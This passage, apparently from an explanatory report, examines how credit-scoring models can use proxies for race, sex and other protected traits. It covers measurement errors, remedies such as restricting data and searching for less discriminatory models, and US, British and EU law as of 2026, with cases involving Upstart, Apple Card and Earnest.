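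The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which isn't true if relatives settle near each other. Xin, Hooker and Huang examined the consequences in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (March 2026). They applied a version that also uses first names to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when they registered, and assigned each voter to the most likely group. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% were Black. But it correctly labelled only 65% of the Black voters, and labelled 32% of them white.

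Such errors can make a lender look fairer than it is. If a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, the true ratio of Black to white approval rates is 0.75. Mixing the two groups in the proportions that the North Carolina errors imply, and leaving out everyone else, changes the apparent approval rates to 78% and 65%. The apparent ratio is then 0.83, high enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

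That calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to who gets approved. Xin and colleagues show that the distortion can go the other way when the two are related. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, then compared racial groups.

| How race was determined | Extra monthly premium, Black voters | Extra monthly premium, Hispanic voters |
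|---|---|---|
| Voters' own statements | $2.66 | $3.55 |
| Estimates, effect of mislabelling alone | $1.71 | $2.52 |
| Estimates, actual result | $3.42 | $3.32 |

All amounts are relative to white voters. Mislabelling alone shrinks the gaps, because many of the people in each estimated minority group are white. But people of any race are more likely to be labelled Black if they live in a mostly Black ZIP code, and premiums also vary by ZIP code. For Black voters, the ZIP code effect was larger than the mislabelling effect, so the estimates overstated the gap by 29%. After controls for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was $1.74 based on the race voters reported and $2.27 based on the estimates.

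Geography probably matters less for bank balances than it did here, where it was one of only three things that could affect the premium. It is therefore hard to guess whether a test of a credit model would overstate or understate the gap. Xin and colleagues review earlier mortgage studies that found overstated gaps in some cases and understated gaps in others. FinRegLab's comparisons of approval rates by race also rely on names and addresses, so changes of a few tenths of a point in the racial gap shouldn't carry much weight.

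### Combinations of traits

A model can pass every fairness test for age and for parenthood and still treat young parents unfairly. Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Models in Credit*, looked for such cases among 129,457 people who had borrowed up to €700 from an online lender in Spain. They began with 3,123 features, most of them from bank transactions, and kept 376 for an XGBoost model. They excluded sex, age, marital status, single parenthood and number of children from training.

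When each of the five traits was considered separately, approval rates, error rates and repayment rates among approved borrowers differed between groups by no more than 10 percentage points. The largest difference was in approval rates, which were 8.2 percentage points lower for divorced people than for married people. The results were quite different when traits were combined. The table compares borrowers under 25 with older borrowers.

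| Borrowers compared | Average odds difference for those under 25 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.006 |
| People without children | +0.023 |
| People with one or two children | −0.121 |
| Married people | −0.151 |

A value of −0.151 means that young married people were about 15 percentage points less likely to be approved than older married people, averaging the gap among those who repaid with the gap among those who didn't. This gap didn't show up in the overall comparison because few young borrowers had families, and young people without children did slightly better than older people without children.

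These differences don't prove that the model used proxies for young parenthood. Only 52% of young borrowers who were married, or who had one or two children, repaid their loans, compared with about 65% of all borrowers. Even a calibrated score would refuse a larger share of good payers in a group that defaults more, as in the two-band example. Kim and colleagues report only the differences in error rates for combinations of traits, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the higher default rate.

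Their results also show that adding bank transactions reduced the gap in approvals between divorced and married people from 12.1 points to about 8.1. With only application and credit bureau data, the lender would have failed that test.

The more combinations a lender examines, the more false alarms it gets. In 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Mastercard project had 24 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, and made predictions for nine industries, which gave 216 results for each measure. When participants trained a model with a fairness constraint, the number of failed checks for one industry fell from five to four, but an age group that had passed one check now failed it.

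### Removing categories of data

The most direct remedy is to keep the most revealing data out of the model. Perry and Schnare (2021), in *Tipping the SCALE*, offer a way to decide which data those are, in a paper on mortgages that the National Association of Realtors paid for. They ask five questions about each type of data, whose initials spell SCALE:

- Societal values: is using the data consistent with general ethical norms?
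- Contextual integrity: does it make sense in the context of lending?
- Accuracy: does it describe the household's situation correctly?
- Legality: would using it have a disparate impact on a protected group?
- Expanded opportunity: would it help more people qualify or reduce their costs, without making decisions less accurate?

A "no" doesn't automatically rule the data out. Perry and Schnare support using rent and utility payments, net monthly cash flow and total savings. They would discourage lenders from using details of where and how a household spends its money, since these could easily stand in for race, ethnicity or sex. Under their approach, Nora's lender would consider her balance and rent payments but disregard her payments to her pharmacy and parish.

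It is unclear how much this would reduce accuracy for bank records. Ignoring benefit payments could also hurt some of the people the rule is meant to protect, as in the Edinburgh data.

The law professor Talia Gillis makes the strongest case against this approach in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). She argues that when a dataset is large and its variables are correlated, nobody can tell from a list of inputs whether a model takes account of race. In her simulation of loan pricing, based on real mortgage data, removing race, removing its proxies and limiting the model to approved inputs all failed to deal with the disparities. In *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), Gillis and the economist Jann Spiess had already shown in a similar simulation that excluding race barely changed the gap in predicted risk between groups. They also found that models trained on different samples of the same population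 could select quite different variables and still make much the same predictions, so a regulator can learn little from the list of variables.

Gillis wants regulators to test outcomes instead, by running each lender's pricing rule on the same set of borrowers and measuring the disparities it produces. She and Spiess compare this to bank stress tests. Using the same borrowers matters because a rule can produce a small gap among one lender's applicants and a large one among another's.

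Her argument is a convincing warning that a clean list of inputs doesn't guarantee neutral decisions, but it doesn't make restrictions pointless. A gap that remains after a lender removes proxies may come from real differences in savings, as with the overdrafts in the earlier example, in which case the restriction hasn't failed. Keeping Nora's gift to a parish out of the model's data also prevents the gift itself from raising or lowering her score. This matters to people who think their religion is none of a lender's business, whether or not the ban changes approval rates.

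### Dropping or fixing a single variable

A narrower remedy is to find the variable responsible for a disparity, remove it and retrain the model. Hurlin and colleagues tried this on a dataset of 1,000 German loans, 310 of them to women. They trained a decision tree without using sex as an input, found that it was still significantly less likely to classify women as good risks, and identified six variables that might be responsible.

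Removing the borrower's credit history, savings or loan purpose didn't eliminate the significant gap, because the retrained tree used other variables as substitutes. Removing the status of the borrower's checking account did, but the AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.673. The researchers then left the tree unchanged and gave every borrower the same value for one variable. Treating everyone as if they had no telephone eliminated the significant gap and lowered the AUC only to 0.833.

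This sacrifices remarkably little, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers trained and tested the models on the same 1,000 loans. They also tried many values and kept those that passed. With only 310 women, a test can easily miss a real gap. Fixing a variable also doesn't establish that it was a proxy. Telephone ownership was only weakly related to sex or default in this dataset, so a lender would struggle to explain why it had caused the problem.

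### Using the trait in training but not in decisions

Pope and Sydnor's method uses the protected trait to keep other inputs from standing in for it. The lender trains a model with the trait included, then scores every applicant using the same value for the trait, such as the average. Two people with the same bank record therefore get the same score, whichever group they belong to.

In the earlier example, this reduces the weight on irregular pay from 6.25 percentage points to 5, but the lender then underestimates group B's losses and overestimates group A's by slightly more than before. With irregular pay as the only other input, the ordinary model predicts an average default rate of 8.75% for group B, whose actual rate is 10%, while the adjusted model predicts 8.5%. The average prediction for group A, whose actual rate is 5%, rises from 6.25% to 6.5%.

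The method also does not reduce disparities that arise from real differences in risk. When the Federal Reserve economists rebuilt their credit scores in a race-neutral way, the average scores of Black and white people barely changed. If a lender has to estimate race with BISG before training the model, the errors in those estimates also affect the model's weights.

Some proposals go further and let the trait affect the decision itself. The Alan Turing Institute reported that adding sex, age and ethnicity to the inputs seemed to improve performance across groups. For the two most common industries, the share of actual spenders that the model identified rose from 29% to 31% and from 37% to 40%. But the model also flagged more customers, and a smaller share of them were spenders. We would expect any model that flags more people to find more spenders and make more false identifications, so these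 results are weak evidence of greater fairness.

A lender, including the one in the two-band example, could also set a lower bar for one group so that good payers in both groups are refused at the same rate. Critics object that two people with the same score can then get different decisions because of their group. Supporters reply that the same score can mean different things for different groups if it measures one of them badly. That argument is reasonable where the lender can show such an error, but it doesn't apply to the two-band example, where the score is equally accurate for both groups in each band.

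### Searching for less discriminatory alternatives

A lender can avoid separate rules for different groups by looking for another single rule that does nearly as well for the business and leaves a smaller gap. It measures the accuracy and disparities of its current model, then builds many alternatives. It can vary the inputs, the settings or the definition of default, or train the model to minimise prediction error plus a penalty for disparity:

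total loss = prediction loss + λ × disparity

Raising λ puts more weight on closing the gap. The lender discards alternative models that are too inaccurate, picks the one with the smallest disparity from the rest, and checks it on new applicants.

Lenders can often find a fairer model, because many different models can predict about equally well. Hurlin and colleagues trained two decision trees on the German loans, changing only the range of settings that the computer searched. One tree passed most of the fairness tests and the other failed nearly all of them. The fairer tree was also more accurate, with an AUC of 0.887 compared with 0.839, so a lender that started with the other could have improved both fairness and accuracy by switching. Better data can also make decisions fairer. In the two-band example, a bank record that identified the 200 people in group B with steady wages and badly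 timed bills would raise the group's approval rate from 60% to 80%, and the adverse impact ratio from 0.75 to 1.

Lenders can't test every possible model. For simple linear models, Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun published a method in 2024 that either finds a less discriminatory alternative within set limits on errors or proves that none exists. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas examined the problem more generally and identified mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search, but found them weak enough that searching is still worthwhile. They also concluded that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative is inadequate, because a model that looks better on existing data may not stay better on new people. The law would need a standard for what counts as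 a reasonable search.

An example shows why they are concerned about new data. Suppose a lender tests 100 alternative models on 1,000 applicants from each group. Each model gives a different decision from the current one for one applicant in ten, but none would have a smaller gap between the groups over many applicants. If the sampling errors are independent, the best alternative will appear to narrow the gap by about 3.5 percentage points by chance. Testing it on new applicants would show that the improvement was not real.

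Critics also object that a lender that chooses a model for its racial results is acting because of race, even if the model doesn't use race as an input. The new model will reject some applicants whom the old one would have approved. The objection is weaker here than against separate cut-offs, since the new model treats people with the same record alike. There is also no special reason to consider the old model correct if a slightly different setting would have produced another that was just as accurate. But the objection becomes stronger as the lender gives up more accuracy to narrow the gap, because it is then harder to argue that the new model serves the business equally well.

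The hardest practical question is how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce disparities. For a lender that makes 100,000 loans of $3,000, an increase in the default rate from 2.0% to 2.1% means 100 more defaults and up to $300,000 in lost principal. Some lenders would consider that loss negligible, and others would refuse to accept it. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the online lender Upstart under an agreement with two advocacy groups. When the firm finished its work in 2024, it and Upstart had been unable to agree on whether the company should adopt a model that reduced disparities for Black applicants but appeared to be less accurate.

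## When the use of a proxy is unlawful, and the cases brought

A lender has a legal reason to give up some accuracy to reduce disparities, as Upstart's monitor wanted, only if it can be liable for harm it didn't intend. In 2026 the federal regulator decided that lenders can't be liable for unintended harm on most consumer loans in the United States. The rules are different for mortgages, under some state laws, and in Britain and the European Union, so the same score can be lawful for one loan and unlawful for another.

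### Federal credit law since July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers all kinds of credit, including Nora's dental loan. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, included disparate impact from 1977 under the name "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 and effective July 21, removed the test and added a statement that the Act does not provide for it.

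Under the old commentary, a practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less disparate way. The commentary's example was a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit, which might exclude more women than men but was probably lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness. Under the new commentary, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of helping or hurting people because of those characteristics.

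Under the bureau's current reading of ECOA, whether the use of a proxy is unlawful therefore depends on intent. In the earlier example, a model gave weight to purchases at a shop solely because group B shopped there more. On this reading, a lender that uses the model without aiming to exclude B does not violate ECOA, but a manager who picks the shop because its customers are mostly from B does.

The law is less clear when a lender tests its model, learns that the shop is a pure proxy and keeps it anyway. In a 1979 constitutional case, *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Under that standard, a court probably wouldn't find intentional discrimination if the lender kept the shop for its predictive value. But when the CFPB discusses punitive damages elsewhere in the rule,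 it describes reckless disregard for the law as a form of intentional behaviour, which a plaintiff could cite in response. The bureau also declined requests to say that statistical imbalances alone can't establish disparate treatment, and left that question to the courts.

The same rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders openly reserve loans for a disadvantaged group. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes.

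### The argument over the statute's wording

ECOA makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other listed traits. The Supreme Court has never decided whether those words cover unintended harm, so both sides of that question cite its decisions on other laws.

The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). In the second case, it relied heavily on the Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which refers to an action's consequences rather than its motive. The CFPB argues that ECOA contains no such phrase and that its prohibition on discrimination therefore covers only disparate treatment.

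Opponents have a good reply from the same 2015 decision. The court also allowed disparate-impact claims under the housing law's section on real-estate lending, which, like ECOA, forbids a business to discriminate but has no phrase about consequences. The bureau answers that the section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if neutral factors could never create liability. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, excuse conduct that would otherwise be intentional discrimination, such as asking about marital status. The distinction is reasonable, but the bureau concedes that the court explained its reading of the lending section only briefly, so the decision could support either result.

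In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and its fellow plaintiffs point out that the court itself used "on the basis of" in *Griggs* to describe barriers with unequal effects. Others who objected to the rule cited ECOA's provision on punitive damages, under which a court considers how far a violation was intentional. They took this to mean that some violations are unintentional. The bureau thinks the provision may refer only to degrees of intent.

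The history of the law favours the opponents more clearly. In 1976, when Congress added race and religion to ECOA, a Senate committee wrote that courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Bills to limit the Act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. Two federal appeals courts have held that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed it without deciding. In the 1982 decision that still stands, American Express had automatically cancelled a woman's card when her husband, the main account holder, died. The bureau replies that none of these courts analysed the statute's text closely, and that a committee report can't add a form of liability missing from the text.

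The two sides also disagree about how disparate-impact law affects lenders. The CFPB fears that it pushes them to balance outcomes by race, which would itself be discrimination and might raise constitutional problems. It also thinks the law discourages new methods, including AI models that could expand access to credit. Opponents objected that the bureau had offered no examples of lenders balancing outcomes by race. They consider the effects test most necessary for automated models, because a model can reproduce past disparities without anyone intending it. This is true of the shop example, where a plaintiff would find no discriminatory motive. But ECOA may still not cover the harm, since Congress may have left a gap.

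The National Fair Housing Alliance filed its suit in Washington on May 27, together with Rise Economy, a California non-profit, and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI. The firms sell fair-lending analysis and software and have a financial interest in the case, since they report losing work because of the rule. A second suit followed on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts. The plaintiffs are the civil rights group National Urban League and an association of community development corporations (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

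The plaintiffs in the first case didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending. Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog on lending law, reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. It says the case will probably reach the Supreme Court eventually, where the conservative majority may well side with the bureau. Even if the plaintiffs win, the ruling may not help applicants who are refused loans in the meantime, because ECOA protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, including one that a court later strikes down.

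### Home loans and state law

Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home and other loans secured by one. The Act would apply to Nora's application if she wanted the $3,000 for a new bathroom instead of dental work. It also protects disabled people and families with children, who are not on ECOA's list.

These cases usually proceed in three steps. The applicant must first show that a particular policy causes disproportionate harm. The lender can then show that the policy serves a legitimate interest, but the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory policy that would serve the same interest. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court warned that a statistical gap isn't enough without a policy that causes it, and said the law targets "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barriers. A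 lender that uses low balances has a much better defence under this standard than one that uses merchant names.

In January 2026, the US housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed to remove its rules on how to decide such claims. This would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that judges would have to work out when claims succeed without the department's regulations to guide them.

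State law can fill some of the gap for loans unrelated to housing. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule under its Law Against Discrimination, which covers lending as well as jobs and housing. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike the rule down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices and leaves them only one way to comply, which federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

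The bankers' argument, like the earlier objection to choosing a model for its racial results, is stronger against separate cut-offs for different groups than against a new model that applies to everyone. The court's ruling will matter outside New Jersey because any state with a similar law could face the same challenge.

Orrick's *Attorneys general pen letter against CFPB's amendments to Regulation B* (2025) reports that a coalition of 21 attorneys general had urged the bureau not to adopt its federal rule. Some supporters of the rule expected it to change less than its critics feared, because lenders would still have to comply with state laws and the Fair Housing Act. That is more likely to be true of a national bank that makes mortgages than of an online lender that makes only small unsecured loans in states without disparate-impact laws.

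### Benefits, child support and part-time pay

US law protects benefit income more firmly than most other information in a bank statement. ECOA forbids a lender to discriminate because all or part of an applicant's income comes from a public assistance programme. These programmes include Social Security, Supplemental Security Income, unemployment compensation and food stamps. The 2026 rule leaves this protection in place. A claim that a lender marked someone down for receiving benefits is a disparate treatment claim, so it never needed the effects test.

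Under the commentary, age is the only protected characteristic that a lender may use as a variable in a statistical score, and it may not count against elderly applicants. A score with a negative weight for "receives a disability benefit" would break this rule even if recipients defaulted more often than other people with similar finances.

A lender may still consider how much income an applicant has and how long it is likely to last. Suppose one applicant earns $2,000 a month in wages, and another earns $1,200 and receives $800 in disability benefits. The lender can't exclude the $800 just because it is a benefit. But it can consider that an unemployment payment will stop in six weeks, as it could with a job that has a fixed end date.

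Transaction categories make this harder to apply. In the Edinburgh study, carers' salaries were much more volatile than their total income, so a model that used only deposits labelled "salary" would make their income look less stable than it was. The modeller may not have seen this as a decision about benefits. A court would have to decide whether the model excluded benefit income because of its source, which is unlawful, or just used a poor measure of stability.

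Regulation B has rules for two other types of income common among mothers. A lender can't discount wages because they come from part-time work. If an applicant relies on child support, the lender has to count it to the extent that it is likely to arrive consistently. Nora's $300 would qualify if earlier statements showed the same payment every month. Applicants don't have to reveal child support if they don't want to rely on it, and lenders who ask about it have to tell them so. That choice gives Nora less privacy when the lender receives her whole statement, since the payment appears there whether or not she mentions it.

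The US Department of Justice enforced this protection in 2012, when it settled with Bank of America over allegations that the bank had asked some mortgage applicants with disability income for letters from their doctors. The bank agreed to compensate the applicants and change its practice. It already knew that these applicants received benefits, and the case did not involve a score that inferred this.

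### Indirect discrimination in Britain

Under the Equality Act 2010, a lender in Britain commits indirect discrimination if it applies a rule to everyone that puts both people with a protected characteristic and the applicant at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can prove that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The lender's intention is irrelevant. Avoiding bad loans is clearly a legitimate aim, so most disputes over credit scores would be about whether the lender could have achieved it in a less harmful way.

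In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court decided that a claimant doesn't have to explain why a rule disadvantages a group. The case concerned a civil service promotion test that older and ethnic minority candidates passed less often, for reasons nobody had established. The ruling matters for complex credit models because an applicant may be able to show that a group is refused more often without knowing which of hundreds of features caused the gap.

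British courts also treat some exact proxies more severely than US regulators do. In *James v. Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Although the council meant only to help pensioners, the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because the criterion itself depended on sex. A defendant generally cannot justify direct discrimination unless it is based on age. A lender that penalised an entry found only in the accounts of one sex would risk the same finding, even if a model had chosen the entry.

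Most entries in a bank statement are much less exact than this. A payment to a pharmacy, for example, doesn't establish that someone is disabled. But the Act also prohibits unjustified unfavourable treatment because of something that results from a disability, if the lender knows about the disability or could reasonably have been expected to know. A lender that marks down applicants for frequent pharmacy payments would struggle to claim ignorance if the same statement shows a disability benefit every month.

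Receiving benefits isn't itself a protected characteristic in Britain, but the wages-only lender in the Edinburgh example could still face a claim for indirect sex discrimination because nearly all the people whose income it underestimated were women. British law gives lenders more freedom to consider age. Financial firms may use it to assess risk, as long as the assessment is based on relevant information from a source it is reasonable to rely on.

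### Limits on data in the European Union

EU equality directives forbid direct and indirect discrimination in services based on race, ethnic origin or sex. Protection against lending discrimination based on religion, disability or age depends more on national law. The EU's top court considered a proxy based on location in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters about six metres high in a mostly Roma district, and at normal height elsewhere. The shopkeeper who complained was not Roma, but the court held that she could also rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because the practice harmed her along with her Roma neighbours.

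The EU goes further for consumer loans by restricting the data lenders may use. Its 2023 consumer credit directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, and the national laws implementing it were due to apply from November 20, 2026. Lenders must assess whether a customer can repay, using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. They may not use data from social networks or the "special categories" of personal data in EU privacy law, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

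This ban is hard to reconcile with the use of a full bank statement. The EU's top court held in 2022 that data can fall into a special category if it reveals a sensitive trait indirectly, for instance when a partner's name indicates sexual orientation. In 2024 it applied similar reasoning to online orders from a pharmacy. If Nora lived in Dublin, her payments to the parish and the pharmacy could be off limits to a lender, even though both reduce what she can afford to repay. The obvious compromise would be to count the amounts but delete the names and categories. A lender could then keep a score built on balances and total outflows almost unchanged, but would find it hard to defend a transformer trained on merchant names.

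The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight. In 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Act doesn't set a maximum gap in approval rates, so equality law will still determine whether a gap is unlawful.

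One European case did end in a finding of discrimination. In 2018 Finland's non-discrimination tribunal ruled against Svea Ekonomi, a credit company that had refused a man credit for an online purchase. It had scored him on his sex, first language, age and place of residence without looking at his own income or payment record, and he would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal ordered the company to stop or face a €100,000 fine. But three of the four inputs (sex, language and age) were themselves protected traits, so the ruling gives little guidance on scores that only infer such traits.

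### Two disputes over where customers shopped

No US court appears to have ruled on whether a score based on spending records relied on an unlawful proxy. The closest case is one that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought in June 2008 against CompuCredit, which marketed credit cards to people with poor credit. According to the FTC's complaint, CompuCredit used a behavioural scoring model under which it could cut a customer's credit limit for payments to businesses including marriage counsellors, bars, pool halls, pawnshops, massage parlours and tyre repair shops.

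The FTC alleged that CompuCredit had advertised credit limits without disclosing that such purchases could reduce them. It also alleged several other deceptive practices, most of them about fees. In December 2008 the company settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to credit customers' accounts with at least $114 million, nearly all of it related to the fees.

The FTC never alleged that the model discriminated against a protected group, although the settlement is often cited as a warning about spending data. The agency also did not dispute that the payments predicted default. A card company would have met the FTC's objection by clearly disclosing the same practice. The settlement did not resolve whether using payments to marriage counsellors violated ECOA, which covers marital status.

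American Express faced a similar controversy a few months later. Kevin Johnson, a Black businessman in Atlanta, returned from his honeymoon in 2008 to find that the company had reduced his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. The company wrote that other customers who had used their cards where he recently shopped "have a poor repayment history with American Express". Johnson had a good payment record and believed the company was judging him by other people's conduct.

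The company denied keeping a blacklist of shops. In early 2009 it told *The New York Times* that it had looked for broader spending patterns and would no longer use them to reduce credit limits. As far as customers could tell, that ended the practice, but no court or regulator determined what the model had measured or whether it had affected Black customers more than others. Congress responded in the Credit CARD Act of 2009 by ordering the Federal Reserve to study such practices, but did not ban them.

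### Apple Card and the missing evidence of sex discrimination

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, described similar differences. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

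The bank based its decisions mainly on credit reports and stated income, and did not use sex as an input. The department analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New York and reported in March 2021 that men and women with similar credit characteristics had received similar results. It found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or disparate impact. Where spouses had received different limits, the investigators attributed the gap to differences in factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. They criticised the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly.

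This is much better evidence than a handful of complaints from well-known customers, and it clears the bank of the accusation that made headlines. But comparing people with similar credit characteristics can't show why those characteristics might differ. A wife who is an authorised user on her husband's card may have a thinner credit record than he does, even if she pays half the bills. The investigation also concerned sex discrimination and credit bureau data rather than bank statements, so it doesn't establish how a cash-flow score would treat the same couple.

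### Schools as proxies at Upstart and Earnest

The online lender Upstart drew criticism for using applicants' education in its underwriting. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted hypothetical applications that differed only in the applicant's college. For a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid nearly $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. The group called this "educational redlining".

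Upstart also had evidence in its favor. In 2017 the CFPB had given it a letter promising, under certain conditions, not to take action over the model. In 2019 the bureau published results from the company's tests, in which the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, with average interest rates 16% lower. The bureau saw no disparities by race, sex or age in those tests that it thought required further analysis.

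Both findings can be true, since a model can approve more people in every group while charging graduates of certain colleges more. Comparing a few invented applicants who differ only in their college can show that the college affected the price. It can't show how much the practice cost real Black borrowers on average, or whether the college mattered because of its link to race or because graduates' earnings differ. Upstart changed how it grouped colleges, and in December 2020 it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to outside monitoring. No court or regulator ruled that using the education data was unlawful.

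In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in a case involving a similar input. The state alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing loans had used the cohort default rate of an applicant's college, which is the share of its former students who default on federal loans within a few years of starting repayment. It said this put Black and Hispanic applicants at greater risk of refusal or worse terms. It also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, failed to test its models for disparate impact and given some people inaccurate reasons for refusals.

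Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to stop the disputed practices and set up a system for overseeing and testing its models. The state obtained these terms without proving intent. The settlement doesn't establish that the default rate was a proxy for race, and the state did not publish a measured gap in approvals. The attorney general relied on Massachusetts consumer protection law as well as ECOA, so a similar action might still be possible there after the federal rule of 2026.

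A lender that uses a college's default rate judges applicants by how other people repaid, as in the American Express letter. Even an applicant with a perfect record can't change how those people repaid. All prediction relies on other people's records to some extent, but where an applicant studied or shopped is weaker evidence about their own finances than a record of bounced payments.

### One type of shop under different laws

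Suppose the shop in the earlier example is a type of grocer that mainly serves an ethnic minority, group B. Its customers include 60% of B and 20% of everyone else, group A. These customers default more often than other applicants, but only because B has a higher default rate than A. A lender refuses anyone who shops there. Whether the refusal is lawful depends on the loan, the country and the lender's reason.

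| How the grocer came to count | US personal loan, under Regulation B | US mortgage, under the Fair Housing Act | Loan in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender chose it to avoid customers from B | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| A model gave it weight, and the lender did not know why | Lawful | Unlawful unless justified | Unlawful unless proportionate |
| The lender found that it was a proxy and kept it | Unclear | Unlawful unless justified | Unlawful unless proportionate |

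A state such as New Jersey may treat the personal loan much like the mortgage. In the EU, the lender would also have to explain why it needed to know which grocer the applicant used, since the total spent on food is enough to work out the applicant's expenses. A court might go further and treat the choice of grocer as data revealing ethnic origin, though this would be less certain than for a donation to a church, because many people buy food from outside their own tradition.

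The justification would be the main issue in the mortgage case. With 1,000 people in each group, the lender approves 80% of A and 40% of B, and 6.7% of approved borrowers default. It can truthfully argue that this is lower than the 7.5% default rate it would get by approving everyone. But suppose the difference in defaults actually comes from repeated overdrafts, which are also three times as common in B. People with repeated overdrafts default 15% of the time, compared with 2.5% for other people.

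The lender could then ignore the grocer and refuse half of those with repeated overdrafts. Even if it chose that half at random, it would approve 90% of A and 70% of B, and only 5.6% of approved borrowers would default. This policy is better for the lender and for both groups, so the applicant would have a strong argument that the rule about the grocer is an unnecessary barrier. If the lender instead refused everyone with repeated overdrafts, it would approve 80% of A and 40% of B, as before, but the gap would be much easier to justify because only 2.5% of approved borrowers would default.

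Before challenging a refusal, an applicant has to find out that their choice of grocer affected it. Regulation B requires US lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, whether or not anyone alleges discrimination. In 2023 the CFPB advised lenders that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason if the decision depended on the type of shop. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the regulation itself.
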